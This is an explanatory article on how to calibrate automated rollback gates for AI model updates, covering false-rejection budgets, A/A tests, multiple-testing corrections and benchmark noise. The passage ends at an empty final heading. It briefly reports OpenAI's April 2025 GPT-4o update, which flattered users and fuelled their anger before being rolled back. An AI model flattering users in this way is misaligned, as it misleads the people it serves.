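# Calibrating automated rollback gates for AI model updates before trusting them

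## How a release gate can reject an unchanged model

Companies that run AI models update them often. An update may involve further training, a cheaper way of running the same model, or an edit to the instructions the model receives with every request. Any of these can accidentally make the model worse, so many companies use a release gate, an automated rule that passes, blocks or rolls back an update based on measurements. The gate compares the candidate (the new version under test) with the incumbent (the version now in service), usually through several checks. Each check compares the two on one metric or one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) and has its own threshold.

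Because its measurements are noisy, a gate can reject a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, even when the two are identical. The rate of these false rejections varies greatly between gates, and engineers can measure it before they let a gate act on its own.

### Where the gate sits and what it decides alone

An update typically goes through offline benchmarks, then a canary, then full release. The candidate model answers test questions in the offline benchmarks, and no user sees the results. During the canary, the candidate serves a small share of live traffic while the incumbent serves the rest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and then a comparison of the two versions on a small number of users.

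Engineers try a new release on a small share of real traffic, called a canary, because offline tests miss faults that only appear under real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, gives the example of a release that fails 20% of its requests. Sending it only 5% of the traffic keeps the overall error rate to 1% instead of 20%, and the engineers still learn that the release is bad.

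Release gating comes from ordinary software and has to be adapted for AI models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) looks at companies that rent a model from a provider and want to gate the provider's updates. It points out that the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs, and that the provider supplies no specification of the model's behaviour to test against. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that canary releases have had little formal study in settings where a model's input data keep shifting, because the data can then change during the canary's own comparison window.

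Gates differ in how much they decide without a person. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. It returned PASS or FAIL to the release tool, which then rolled forward, rolled back or alerted someone. If one check failed, the whole evaluation failed. The designers left out confidence scores because the release tool would then have had to make the decision.

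*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant built on a language model. The gate tracks five measures, including task success, response time and safety. If all five meet their thresholds, it promotes the new build. If any measure falls past a critical limit, for instance 70% of its threshold, the gate rejects the build. An engineer reviews any build that falls in between.

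### Two ways to be wrong

A false rejection (type I error) happens when the gate blocks or rolls back a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent. A missed regression (type II error) happens when the gate passes a candidate that is worse by an amount that matters. If a candidate is worse by too little to matter, either verdict is tolerable.

Many checks turn the measured gap between the versions into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two versions were equally good. People often misread it as the probability that the candidate is fine. The check rejects the candidate when the p-value falls below a significance threshold that the engineers set beforehand, usually 0.05 by convention. If the p-values are correct, the threshold is also the check's false-rejection rate, so at 0.05 an equally good candidate fails about one time in twenty.

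Power is the probability that a check flags a regression of a given size. The size must be stated because the same check may almost always catch a ten-point drop but rarely catch a one-point drop.

### A one-point rule on 500 questions

Many gates use a fixed margin instead of a p-value. Suppose a gate blocks any drop of one percentage point or more on a 500-question benchmark, which means a net loss of at least five correct answers. Suppose also that 10% of the answers flip between runs, meaning that one run gets the question right and the other gets it wrong.

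When the same model is on both sides of the comparison, about 50 questions flip. Each flip is equally likely to favour either run, so the flips behave like 50 coin tosses, and the one-point rule rejects the model whenever tails lead heads by five or more. That happens about a quarter of the time. The rule is therefore equivalent to a test with a significance threshold of roughly 0.26, which is higher than an engineer would deliberately choose.

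*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives that the variance of the score difference between two equally good versions is the flip rate divided by the number of questions. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a one-point drop is ordinary random variation.

An unchanged model flips answers for two main reasons. First, language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Second, even at temperature zero, tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware, the serving software and the other requests in the same batch. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same evaluation of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, twice with the identical command, 1.3% of the scores flipped. At that flip rate, the one-point rule would reject an identical model only about 4% of the time.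 They treat a flip rate of 10% as typical when comparing a model with a compressed version of itself. An engineer can't tell from the rule alone which of these situations applies.

Widening the margin reduces false rejections but lets more real regressions through. The table gives both rates for the 500-question benchmark with 10% flips, using a candidate two points worse than the incumbent as the real regression.

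| The rule blocks a drop of | Rejects an identical model | Catches a true two-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or more | 26% | 78% |
| 2 points or more | 9% | 53% |
| 3 points or more | 2% | 26% |

None of the three margins is good at both passing an unchanged model and catching a two-point drop. With this much noise, 500 questions are too few to detect a drop that small reliably, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

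*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports an experiment at the consultancy Verne with results much like those of the invented example. Arnob ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten times on the same 150 maths problems, at temperature 0.7, with nothing changed between runs. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that counts a gap of three points as a change fired on 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, or 22%. This percentage is rough because the 45 pairs reuse the same ten runs. The rule also counts gaps in either direction, so a gate that blocks only drops would fire about half as often. A statistical test that compared the runs problem by problem fired on none of the pairs.

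### Two copies of one model

When a gate blocks a candidate in a real release, the team seldom finds out how that candidate would have done, because it never goes into full service. The team therefore usually can't tell whether the rejection was correct.

An A/A test runs the full comparison with the same model on both sides. The gate should pass the model, so any rejection is false. Over enough repeated tests, the share of runs that end in rejection estimates the gate's false-rejection rate. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values*, written by the team behind the company's online experimentation platform, explains that a sound check should produce p-values below any given threshold in about that share of A/A tests, such as below 0.05 in about 5% and below 0.2 in about 20%. A check that clearly departs from this pattern has a fault in its data or formula.

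A gate can reject an unchanged model if it treats related observations as independent. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a gate for an AI agent that talks with users. Before using it on a real release, the developers repeatedly split their data into halves with no real difference between them and ran the gate on each pair. The first version treated each conversation turn as independent and raised an alarm when a metric differed by two standard errors, which should give a false alarm about 5% of the time on any one metric. It raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because turns from the same user resemble each other and a few heavy users can move a rate by themselves. The developers then switched to a test that groups the data by user and set the thresholds on half of the splits. On the remaining splits, the gate's seven metrics together gave a false alarm 4.5%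 of the time, against a target of 5%.

At the service's current traffic, the repaired gate catches only large regressions. No A/A test could have exposed this weakness, because a gate that never fires would pass every one. The developers therefore ran a separate experiment to measure how large a drop must be for the gate to catch it.

### What each error costs

Most obviously, a false rejection stops a release and starts a search for a cause that is not there. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, describes a firmware update to machines that run AI workloads. Six days into the rollout, at 1:14 a.m., the automation froze it because too many machines in one zone had rebooted uncleanly. A known hardware fault had left those machines stuck for hours before the update reached them. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, resumed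 the rollout, and finished nine days later. A rollout on that fleet normally takes two weeks, so the freeze can't have added much delay. But it led to a night-time call-out and an investigation that, Vashishtha says, began by assuming the team had broken something.

A gate can sometimes keep a known fault in place by rejecting its repair. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests a gate that decides whether an AI system for credit decisions may adopt changes to its own supporting code. In one set of ten trials with a fixed tolerance of 0.005, the gate rejected the exact repair needed 24 times, and the system recovered in only five trials. The repair altered many cases at once, and the gate counted those spoiled by random execution errors as regressions. When the tolerance was doubled, the system recovered in all ten trials. No harmful change got through at either setting, so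 the experiment didn't measure how much protection the stricter tolerance added.

False alerts also erode staff trust in the gate, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report from Netflix in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary. Davidovič and Beyer record incidents in which users disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken release, and they attribute many of these to a general mistrust of complex automation. They also describe users who assume the verdict is wrong and retry. Their software learned each service's normal behaviour from past evaluations, so enough retries of a dangerous release would train it to stop flagging the danger.

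A team with too many false alarms can loosen its thresholds, but the gate will then miss more regressions. Maiorano set the threshold for task success at 80%, when the assistant's usual rate was 92 to 95%, and saw no spurious rollbacks in 38 runs. At that threshold, a build's task success could fall from 93% to 81% and the build could still be released.

Two recent cases show what can happen when testing misses a regression. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Offline evaluations and a small user test had looked good, and people at the company chose to launch even though a few expert testers had felt that something was off. The update had reached all users by April 25. The rollback started on April 28 and took around 24 hours. A year later, engineers at Anthropic added a line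 to the standing instructions of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to shorten its answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. The change went live on April 16, 2026. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one of them, and the company withdrew the line on April 20.

OpenAI had no release check for flattery, and Anthropic's first set of evaluations did not detect the drop. As far as these accounts show, neither company had set a threshold too loosely, but doing so would cause the same harm. On the 500-question benchmark, a rule that blocks a release when the score drops by three points or more would catch a true three-point drop only about half the time.

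### An invented lab

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical lab that releases 50 model updates a year. Its gate runs 20 checks on each update. In the offline stage, the lab runs the same 6,000-item benchmark on both the candidate and the incumbent for every update. A candidate that passes goes to a 48-hour canary. The gate reads the canary results every hour and can trigger a rollback at any reading.

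That comes to 1,000 individual check results a year, and the gate has 48 chances to roll back each canary. If the lab instead relied only on the one-point rule, with 500 questions and 10% of answers flipping, it would reject about 13 of its 50 updates a year even if all of them were harmless.

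## Setting a budget for false rejections

A false-rejection budget is the highest rate of false rejections per release that a lab accepts. The easiest way to choose it is to decide how many needless rollbacks a year are acceptable, because a team has some idea of what one costs. The team can then calculate the threshold for each check from that number.

Using a conventional 5% threshold for every check can make a gate reject most harmless updates. Suppose the invented lab runs 20 statistically independent checks, each of which rejects a model identical to the current one 5% of the time. An identical model passes all 20 with probability 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the gate rejects it 64% of the time. Over 50 harmless updates a year, that comes to about 32 false rejections.

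### One false rollback a year

Suppose the lab tolerates one false rollback a year, counting a rejection at the offline stage as a rollback. With 50 releases a year, that allows a false-rejection rate of 2% per release. Dividing the 2% equally among 20 checks leaves 0.1% for each, so a check may reject a release only when its p-value is below 0.001.

The budget of one false rollback a year is an average, so a lab that meets it exactly will have none in about 36% of years and two or more in about 26%. A second false rollback in the same year is therefore weak evidence that the gate is broken.

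Dividing the budget by the number of checks is the Bonferroni correction. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are related. Each check's 0.1% must cover the whole release, including all 48 hourly readings if the check runs in the canary.

The Holm correction is a common refinement of Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 2%/20, the next with 2%/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Holm flags at least as many checks as Bonferroni for the same overall error rate. But if a gate blocks whenever any check fails, using Holm doesn't change the verdict, because both methods flag something only when the smallest p-value is below 0.1%. The extra flags mainly help engineers find out what else went wrong. Schultzberg, Ankargren and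 Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prefer Bonferroni for Spotify's product experiments, partly because Holm's confidence intervals are harder to explain and sometimes have no finite bounds.

Both corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Other corrections limit the false discovery rate, which *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) defines as the expected proportion of discoveries that are false. When the new model is identical to the old one, every alarm is false, so capping the false discovery rate at 2% also caps the chance of rejecting that model at 2%. The usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.2%, the third-smallest with 0.3% and so on. Two checks with p-values of 0.0015 would block a release under this procedure but not under Bonferroni.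 The procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for a lab worried about mild damage in several places at once, provided the checks are independent or positively correlated.

Checks in a real gate often overlap. For example, a server fault that slows responses may also cause timeouts and failed tasks, so three checks raise the same false alarm. The table shows the effect of this overlap on the lab's 20 checks, assuming normally distributed noise.

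| Correlation between any two checks | Gate rejects an identical model, 5% per check | Gate rejects an identical model, 0.1% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 1 (all move together) | 5% | 0.1% |

When the checks are positively correlated, the Bonferroni correction keeps the gate's false-rejection rate below the budget, but it sets stricter thresholds for rejection than necessary, so the gate catches fewer bad updates. The lab can recover some of this lost power by merging checks that measure nearly the same thing. It can also measure the whole gate's false-rejection rate in A/A tests and loosen the rejection thresholds until the rate reaches 2%.

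The shares need not be equal, as long as they add up to 2%. If five of the 20 checks cover safety, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, the lab could give each of these 0.3% and divide the remaining 0.5% among the other 15, or about 0.03% each. With equal shares, each check has about a 66% chance of catching a regression that shifts its metric by 3.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the noise in the measured difference). With the unequal split, the chance is 77% for a safety check and 54% for an ordinary one. The lab would miss fewer safety regressions but more in areas such as writing style, and would still expect one false rollback a year.

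### Proving harm or proving harmlessness

So far the gate has followed a block-on-harm rule, under which a candidate passes unless some check produces strong evidence that it is worse. A gate can instead follow a prove-harmless rule, which requires the candidate to pass a non-inferiority test on every check. Each test starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least some margin, and the candidate passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

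Schultzberg and colleagues show that the two rules need different significance thresholds. Under block-on-harm, each additional check is another chance to reject a good candidate, so the threshold has to shrink as checks are added. Under prove-harmless, a candidate that is worse than the margin on one metric must still pass that metric's test. If that test wrongly passes such a candidate at most 5% of the time, the whole gate does too, however many other checks it has, so the threshold needs no correction.

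An identical model has to pass all 20 tests, so to keep false rejections at 2% per release, each test must pass an identical model 99.9% of the time. Making the tests this strict about rejecting a model reduces their power unless they use more data.

The table applies both rules to 20 independent checks, each on a separate benchmark where 10% of answers flip between runs. Block-on-harm uses the 0.1% threshold, and prove-harmless uses a two-point margin and a 5% threshold. In the last column, the candidate is two points worse on one benchmark and unchanged on the rest.

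| Rule | Questions per check | A check blocks when | Gate rejects an identical model | Gate blocks the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-on-harm | 500 | the score drops more than 4.4 points | 2% | 6% |
| Block-on-harm | 6,000 | the score drops more than 1.3 points | 2% | 97% |
| Prove-harmless | 500 | the score rises less than 0.3 points | almost always | almost always |
| Prove-harmless | 6,000 | the score drops more than 1.3 points | 1% | 95% |

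With 6,000 questions per check, the block-on-harm and prove-harmless rules nearly agree, because both reject a candidate when a measured drop exceeds about 1.3 points. With 500 questions, block-on-harm keeps false rejections within budget but misses almost every two-point drop. Prove-harmless almost never passes a bad candidate, but an identical model would pass only if it happened to score higher than the current one on all 20 benchmarks.

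If a team uses the prove-harmless test on small benchmarks, its gate will reject nearly every update, and the team may mistake this for a software fault. At a 10% flip rate and a two-point margin, each check needs about 5,600 questions to stay within the lab's false-rejection budget. Spotify uses both kinds of test on its guardrail metrics, requiring them to pass a non-inferiority test and also testing them for deterioration.

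A three-verdict rule adds "inconclusive" for data that prove neither harm nor harmlessness. On a 500-question check with the settings above, an identical model passes 41% of the time, fails 0.1% of the time and gets an inconclusive verdict the rest of the time. Across 20 such checks, at least one inconclusive verdict is practically certain, so the gate's false-rejection rate depends almost entirely on how the lab handles them. If an inconclusive verdict blocks the update, the three-verdict rule rejects identical models as often as the prove-harmless rule does. If an engineer decides instead, the lab needs to plan for about 50 reviews a year.

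### AgentAssay's verdicts

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a three-verdict gate for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often with outside tools. The software runs the old and new agents repeatedly on each test scenario and compares their success rates. Each scenario's verdict depends on the p-value, the observed drop in the success rate, and the power to detect a drop of a chosen size, δ.

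- **Fail:** the p-value is below the threshold and the observed difference is at least δ.
- **Pass:** the p-value is at or above the threshold and the power is at least the chosen target.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

The suite fails if any scenario fails and passes only if every scenario passes. Requiring enough statistical power before a pass is sound, because a test with very little data would otherwise pass almost anything. Two features of the design cause problems in practice.

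The trial limit is one. To control cost, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per scenario in a typical release pipeline and describes this as adequate for drops of 15 points or more at a 5% threshold. The paper's own formula disagrees. For an old agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a new one that succeeds 75% of the time, with a power target of 90%, the formula gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 106 trials per version.

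Meeting the power condition for a 15-point drop takes 49 trials even if the old agent never fails, so no scenario can pass with 30. If the old agent succeeds 90% of the time, 30 trials are enough only for drops of about 31 points or more.

The other problem is that the rule returns "fail" only if the observed drop is at least δ. Bhardwaj states a theorem that, with enough trials, the rule returns "fail" at least 90% of the time when the true drop is exactly δ. But if δ and the true drop are both 15 points, the observed drop falls below 15 about half the time, however many trials there are, so the rule returns "fail" only about half the time. In the appendix proof, Bhardwaj notes that the observed drop reaches δ with probability one half, then concludes that both of the rule's conditions hold together with probability 90%. Two conditions can't hold together more often than the less likely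 one holds alone. With 106 trials per version, the true drop would have to be about 22 points for the rule to return "fail" 90% of the time.

The table covers one scenario, in which the old agent succeeds 90% of the time, δ is 15 points, the threshold is 5% and the power target is 90%. The figures are normal approximations.

| New agent | Trials per version | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
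| Identical | 30 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Identical | 106 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |
| 15 points worse | 30 | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 15 points worse | 106 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With 106 trials, the rule stops 90% of the 15-point regressions if inconclusive results also block the release. It also blocks an identical agent 5% of the time on this one scenario. Bhardwaj applies the Holm correction across scenarios, which can keep the false rejection rate for a 20-scenario suite near 5%, but meeting the power target at the stricter threshold takes about 200 trials per version. With 30 trials, blocking on inconclusive results blocks every release, including identical ones.

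Bhardwaj defines the gate so that an inconclusive suite goes to a person for review. But the software reports that outcome to the release pipeline as exit code 2, and pipelines generally treat any nonzero code as a failure. The gate therefore blocks the update unless someone configures code 2 as a warning.

The experiments don't show how the rule behaves on real regressions. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models, but success rates stayed at 100% in the comparison of testing methods, and experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. A separate AgentAssay test compares patterns of tool use, length and cost, and it detected "behavioral changes" with a reported power of 86%. Because there was no known regression to detect, that figure doesn't measure how often the test catches regressions, and some or all of the alarms may have been false.

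In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) requires separate evidence for each verdict. "Safe" means that the candidate is worse by less than a stated tolerance, and "regression" means that it is worse by any amount. If the data support neither verdict, the audit keeps collecting data, using methods that stay valid however often someone checks the results.

The audit relies on the fact that two models get the same score wherever they give the same answer. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the candidate's accuracy can be at most one point lower, and this holds without checking whether any answer is correct. In tests on 785 pairs of models, the audit passed 56% of the harmless updates without any human labels and raised no false alarms. The guarantee covers tasks such as classification, where the answer alone determines the score. It doesn't cover open-ended text graded by a judge,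 which is much of what a language-model gate has to assess.

### How many rejections are false

The false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable updates that the gate blocks, so at a 2% rate, the share of rejections that are false can be much higher than 2%. Suppose the lab tests 50 updates a year, 10% of them are truly worse, and the gate catches 80% of those. On average, the gate blocks four of the five worse updates and 2% of the other 45, or 0.9. About 18% of its 4.9 rejections a year are therefore false.

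Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use "false positive risk" for the same quantity in product experiments, the probability that a statistically significant result is a false positive. If π is the share of changes with no real effect, α the false-positive rate and 1 − β the power, then

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

For the lab, that is 0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 18%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate 22% for companies where 10% of ideas succeed, including Booking.com and Netflix. Their figure is higher because they use an α of 2.5% instead of 2%. The same arithmetic applies to a release gate, although the mistake there is blocking a harmless change rather than crediting a useless one with an improvement.

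The share of rejections that are false depends heavily on how many updates are truly worse. If only 2% of the lab's updates were worse, 55% of its rejections would be false, even with the gate within budget. Low power also raises the share. At 20% power, with 10% of updates worse, 47% of rejections would be false. If all 20 checks were left at 5%, at least 85% of rejections would be false, and engineers would have good reason to assume that any rejection was a mistake.

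Data from real product experiments suggest that such shares are common. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examines 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimates that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. The main cause was the large share of tested changes that had no effect, about 70%, rather than low statistical power. That share may well be different for model updates, so these figures are only a rough guide for a release gate.

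A lab can try to estimate what share of its own updates are truly worse. In a comment attached to their paper, Kohavi gives a formula that recovers the share of real effects from the overall rate of significant results. Adapted to the gate, the formula estimates the share of worse updates as the rejection rate minus 2%, divided by the power minus 2%. Five rejections in 50 updates would imply that about 10% of updates are worse. But if chance had produced three rejections instead, the estimate would be 5%, and with eight it would be 18%. One year of releases therefore gives only a rough estimate, which also depends on knowing the gate's power.

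A/A tests can't measure what share of updates are truly worse, and an engineer needs that share to decide how much to trust a given rollback.

### Budgets over a long series of updates

False rejections add up but don't compound. When the gate wrongly blocks a candidate, the incumbent stays in service and the gate compares the next candidate with the same model. A wrongly passed candidate becomes the new incumbent, so the gate compares the next candidate with a slightly worse model.

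Suppose each of the lab's 50 updates in a year makes the model half a point worse on its 6,000-question benchmark, with 10% of answers flipping. A block-on-harm check with a 0.1% false-rejection rate blocks only observed drops above 1.3 points, so it passes about 97% of these updates, and the model loses about 24 points by the end of the year. A prove-harmless check with a two-point margin has almost the same cut-off, so it does no better. A one-point margin would pass only about a third of the updates, but the model would still lose about eight points, and the check would reject an identical model 21% of the time.

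A lab is unlikely to ship 50 small declines in a row, but small declines can add up. In medicine, a series of drugs, each "not much worse" than the last, can end up much worse than the original, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, each proposed change lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. A policy that tested each change only against the latest approved version, with a five-point margin, approved about nine changes on average. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72%, more than the margin for any single change.

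Testing against the original version alone prevented most of that decline but failed in another simulation, where the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Because the original was poor, almost any later model could beat it, and the policy kept approving changes that undid earlier gains. That policy finished at 75%, compared with 80% for the policy that tested against the latest version.

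Feng and colleagues therefore propose testing each candidate against every previously approved version, from oldest to newest. As with prove-harmless, the candidate must pass every test, so the significance level needs no correction for the number of tests. This policy finished close to the best in both simulations, but it was slower to adopt good changes. When every proposed change was a large improvement, accuracy averaged 75% over the run, compared with 77% for testing against only the latest version.

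The budget also has to account for the number of updates. Suppose the lab wanted at most a 5% chance of *ever* passing an update that was worse by the two-point margin. If the series of updates has no end, the share of that 5% given to each test has to shrink over time. If each share is proportional to one over the square of the update's position in the series, the 50th update gets about 0.0012%. At that level, a 6,000-question non-inferiority check would reject an identical model about a quarter of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for the first update. Researchers use the term "alpha-death" for a gate becoming so strict that it can hardly approve anything.

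Feng and colleagues avoid it by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive periods. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. In a variant, the gate also earns budget when it finds a model that is clearly better than the previous best. Both versions limit the rate of bad approvals, but neither guarantees that there will be none. Balachandran, by contrast, offers a single error budget for an unlimited series of promotions, and notes that the method could be extended to earn budget back.

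These guarantees on the error rate hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as the follow-up *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. In the 2019 simulations, the window method did poorly when the ranking of the models kept changing. Users of a consumer AI service regularly find new uses for it, so it may be closer to that case than to one with stable data.

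A stricter alternative is to pass only updates that show a clear improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied conventional prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, on several collections of datasets. When a rule accepted any gain on the validation data, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on fresh data. Most of these errors came from small gains. When the measured gain was half a point or less, 38% to 64% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model. Sunaryono's gate chooses an update on one part of the data, judges it on another, and requires the lower end of the estimated gain to exceed a margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less.

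Such a gate is meant to reject a model identical to the current one, since Sunaryono counts a tie as a false improvement. It suits updates intended to improve quality. A lab that wants to release a cheaper version of the same model needs a gate that accepts ties.

A simple way for the invented lab to protect against slow decline is to add a 21st check that compares each candidate with the version in service in January. If 10% of answers still flipped between versions that far apart, this check would block most candidates once the total loss passed about 1.3 points. More than 10% would probably flip, which would raise the cut-off somewhat. The check also needs its own share of the 2%. Once the model in service has declined past the cut-off, the check will often reject an exact copy of it. If that happens, the engineers should investigate the model in service before the gate.

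## Measuring noise in benchmark comparisons

Most of the lab's thresholds so far assume that 10% of answers flip between two versions. The true figure varies by benchmark, so the lab has to measure the noise in its own comparisons.

### Why the same model scores differently twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one partly at random. If the temperature is zero, the software instead always picks the most probable token, which in theory makes every run identical.

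In practice the runs still differ, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the changes in order mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which its software adds numbers. A user can't control how busy the server is, so the same request can produce slightly different sums. The lab's engineers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

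A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The team tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One small reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a 30-problem maths contest, and 1 point on the 500-problem MATH500. Part of that gap arises because AIME'24 has fewer problems. When the team used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the variation nearly vanished on both.

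Serving software can also run in a deterministic mode that fixes the order of additions whatever the batch size. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, documents such a mode in *Batch Invariance*. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar server, took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times. Without such a mode, a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

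A deterministic mode may not work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw numerical outputs in four deterministic configurations of the same two servers. Three of the four configurations produced matching outputs in every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches with Gemma 3 4B.

A perfectly deterministic A/A test can reveal software faults, but it can't measure how often a gate rejects a good candidate by chance. The test compares the incumbent with an exact copy, which gives the same answers, so it would never end in a rejection. A real candidate has different weights or different arithmetic, so even one that is just as good will get some questions right that the incumbent got wrong, and miss others.

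Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is also a mistake unless users get the model at that temperature. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a true/false example in which setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in the answers but triples the minimum variance that repeated sampling could have reached. Lowering the temperature can also change what the benchmark measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a coding model solved 31.4% of its tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

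### Noise from questions and noise from answers

A benchmark score varies for two reasons. A different set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently. Miller writes the variance of a score on N questions as

variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / N,

where x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly and σ² is the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next. The first term is question noise and the second is answer noise.

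If the two versions answer different questions, one may get an easier set. A paired comparison gives both the same questions and measures the difference on each, so difficulty that affects both equally cancels out. When both versions are the same model, the expected difference is zero on every question and only answer noise remains. But if a retrained candidate has improved at algebra and become worse at geometry, some question noise remains too, because another set of questions might have contained more geometry.

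*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured question noise and answer noise across many pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model. A candidate and its incumbent often share a starting model too, so most of the noise in a release gate probably comes from the answers.

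### Counting the flips

The paired comparison needs only two counts. Let b be the number of questions that only the incumbent got right, and c the number that only the candidate got right. The score drop is (b − c)/N, where N is the total number of questions. Questions that both versions got right, or both got wrong, cancel out in the subtraction.

Flips between equally good versions behave like coin tosses, as in the 500-question example, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

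p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published the original two-sided version in 1947. It is exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation, and one-sided because only a drop counts against the candidate.

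The standard error follows from the same counts. Score each question +1 if only the incumbent got it right, −1 if only the candidate did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the drop, and the average of their squares is the flip rate. The variance for one question is therefore the flip rate minus the square of the true drop. For equally good versions the true drop is zero, so

standard error of the score difference = √(flip rate / N).

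With 6,000 items and 10% flips, the invented lab's standard error is √(0.10/6,000), or 0.41 points. An engineer who wrongly treated the two runs as independent would calculate √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/6,000), or 0.91 points, at 50% accuracy.

Suppose 330 questions are answered correctly only by the incumbent and 270 only by the candidate. The score has dropped by one point, and the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.008. With the wrong standard error, the p-value would be 0.14. At the lab's threshold of 0.1%, the paired test blocks the candidate once losses reach 339 against 261 gains, a drop of 1.3 points. The wrong formula wouldn't block it until the drop reached 2.8 points. A gate using that formula would almost never reject an unchanged model, but it would catch a true two-point drop only about 2% of the time, compared with 97% for the paired test.

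The exact test uses the flips observed in the release itself, so the lab needs to guess the flip rate only for planning. Wang's rule of thumb is that two models that each answer every question once have a flip rate of roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy that gives 25%, compared with the 10% that Kübler and colleagues treat as typical for a compressed model. If a heavily retrained candidate flipped 25% of the lab's answers, the standard error would be 0.65 points and the cut-off would rise from 1.3 points to 2.0.

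### Amazon's test on compressed models

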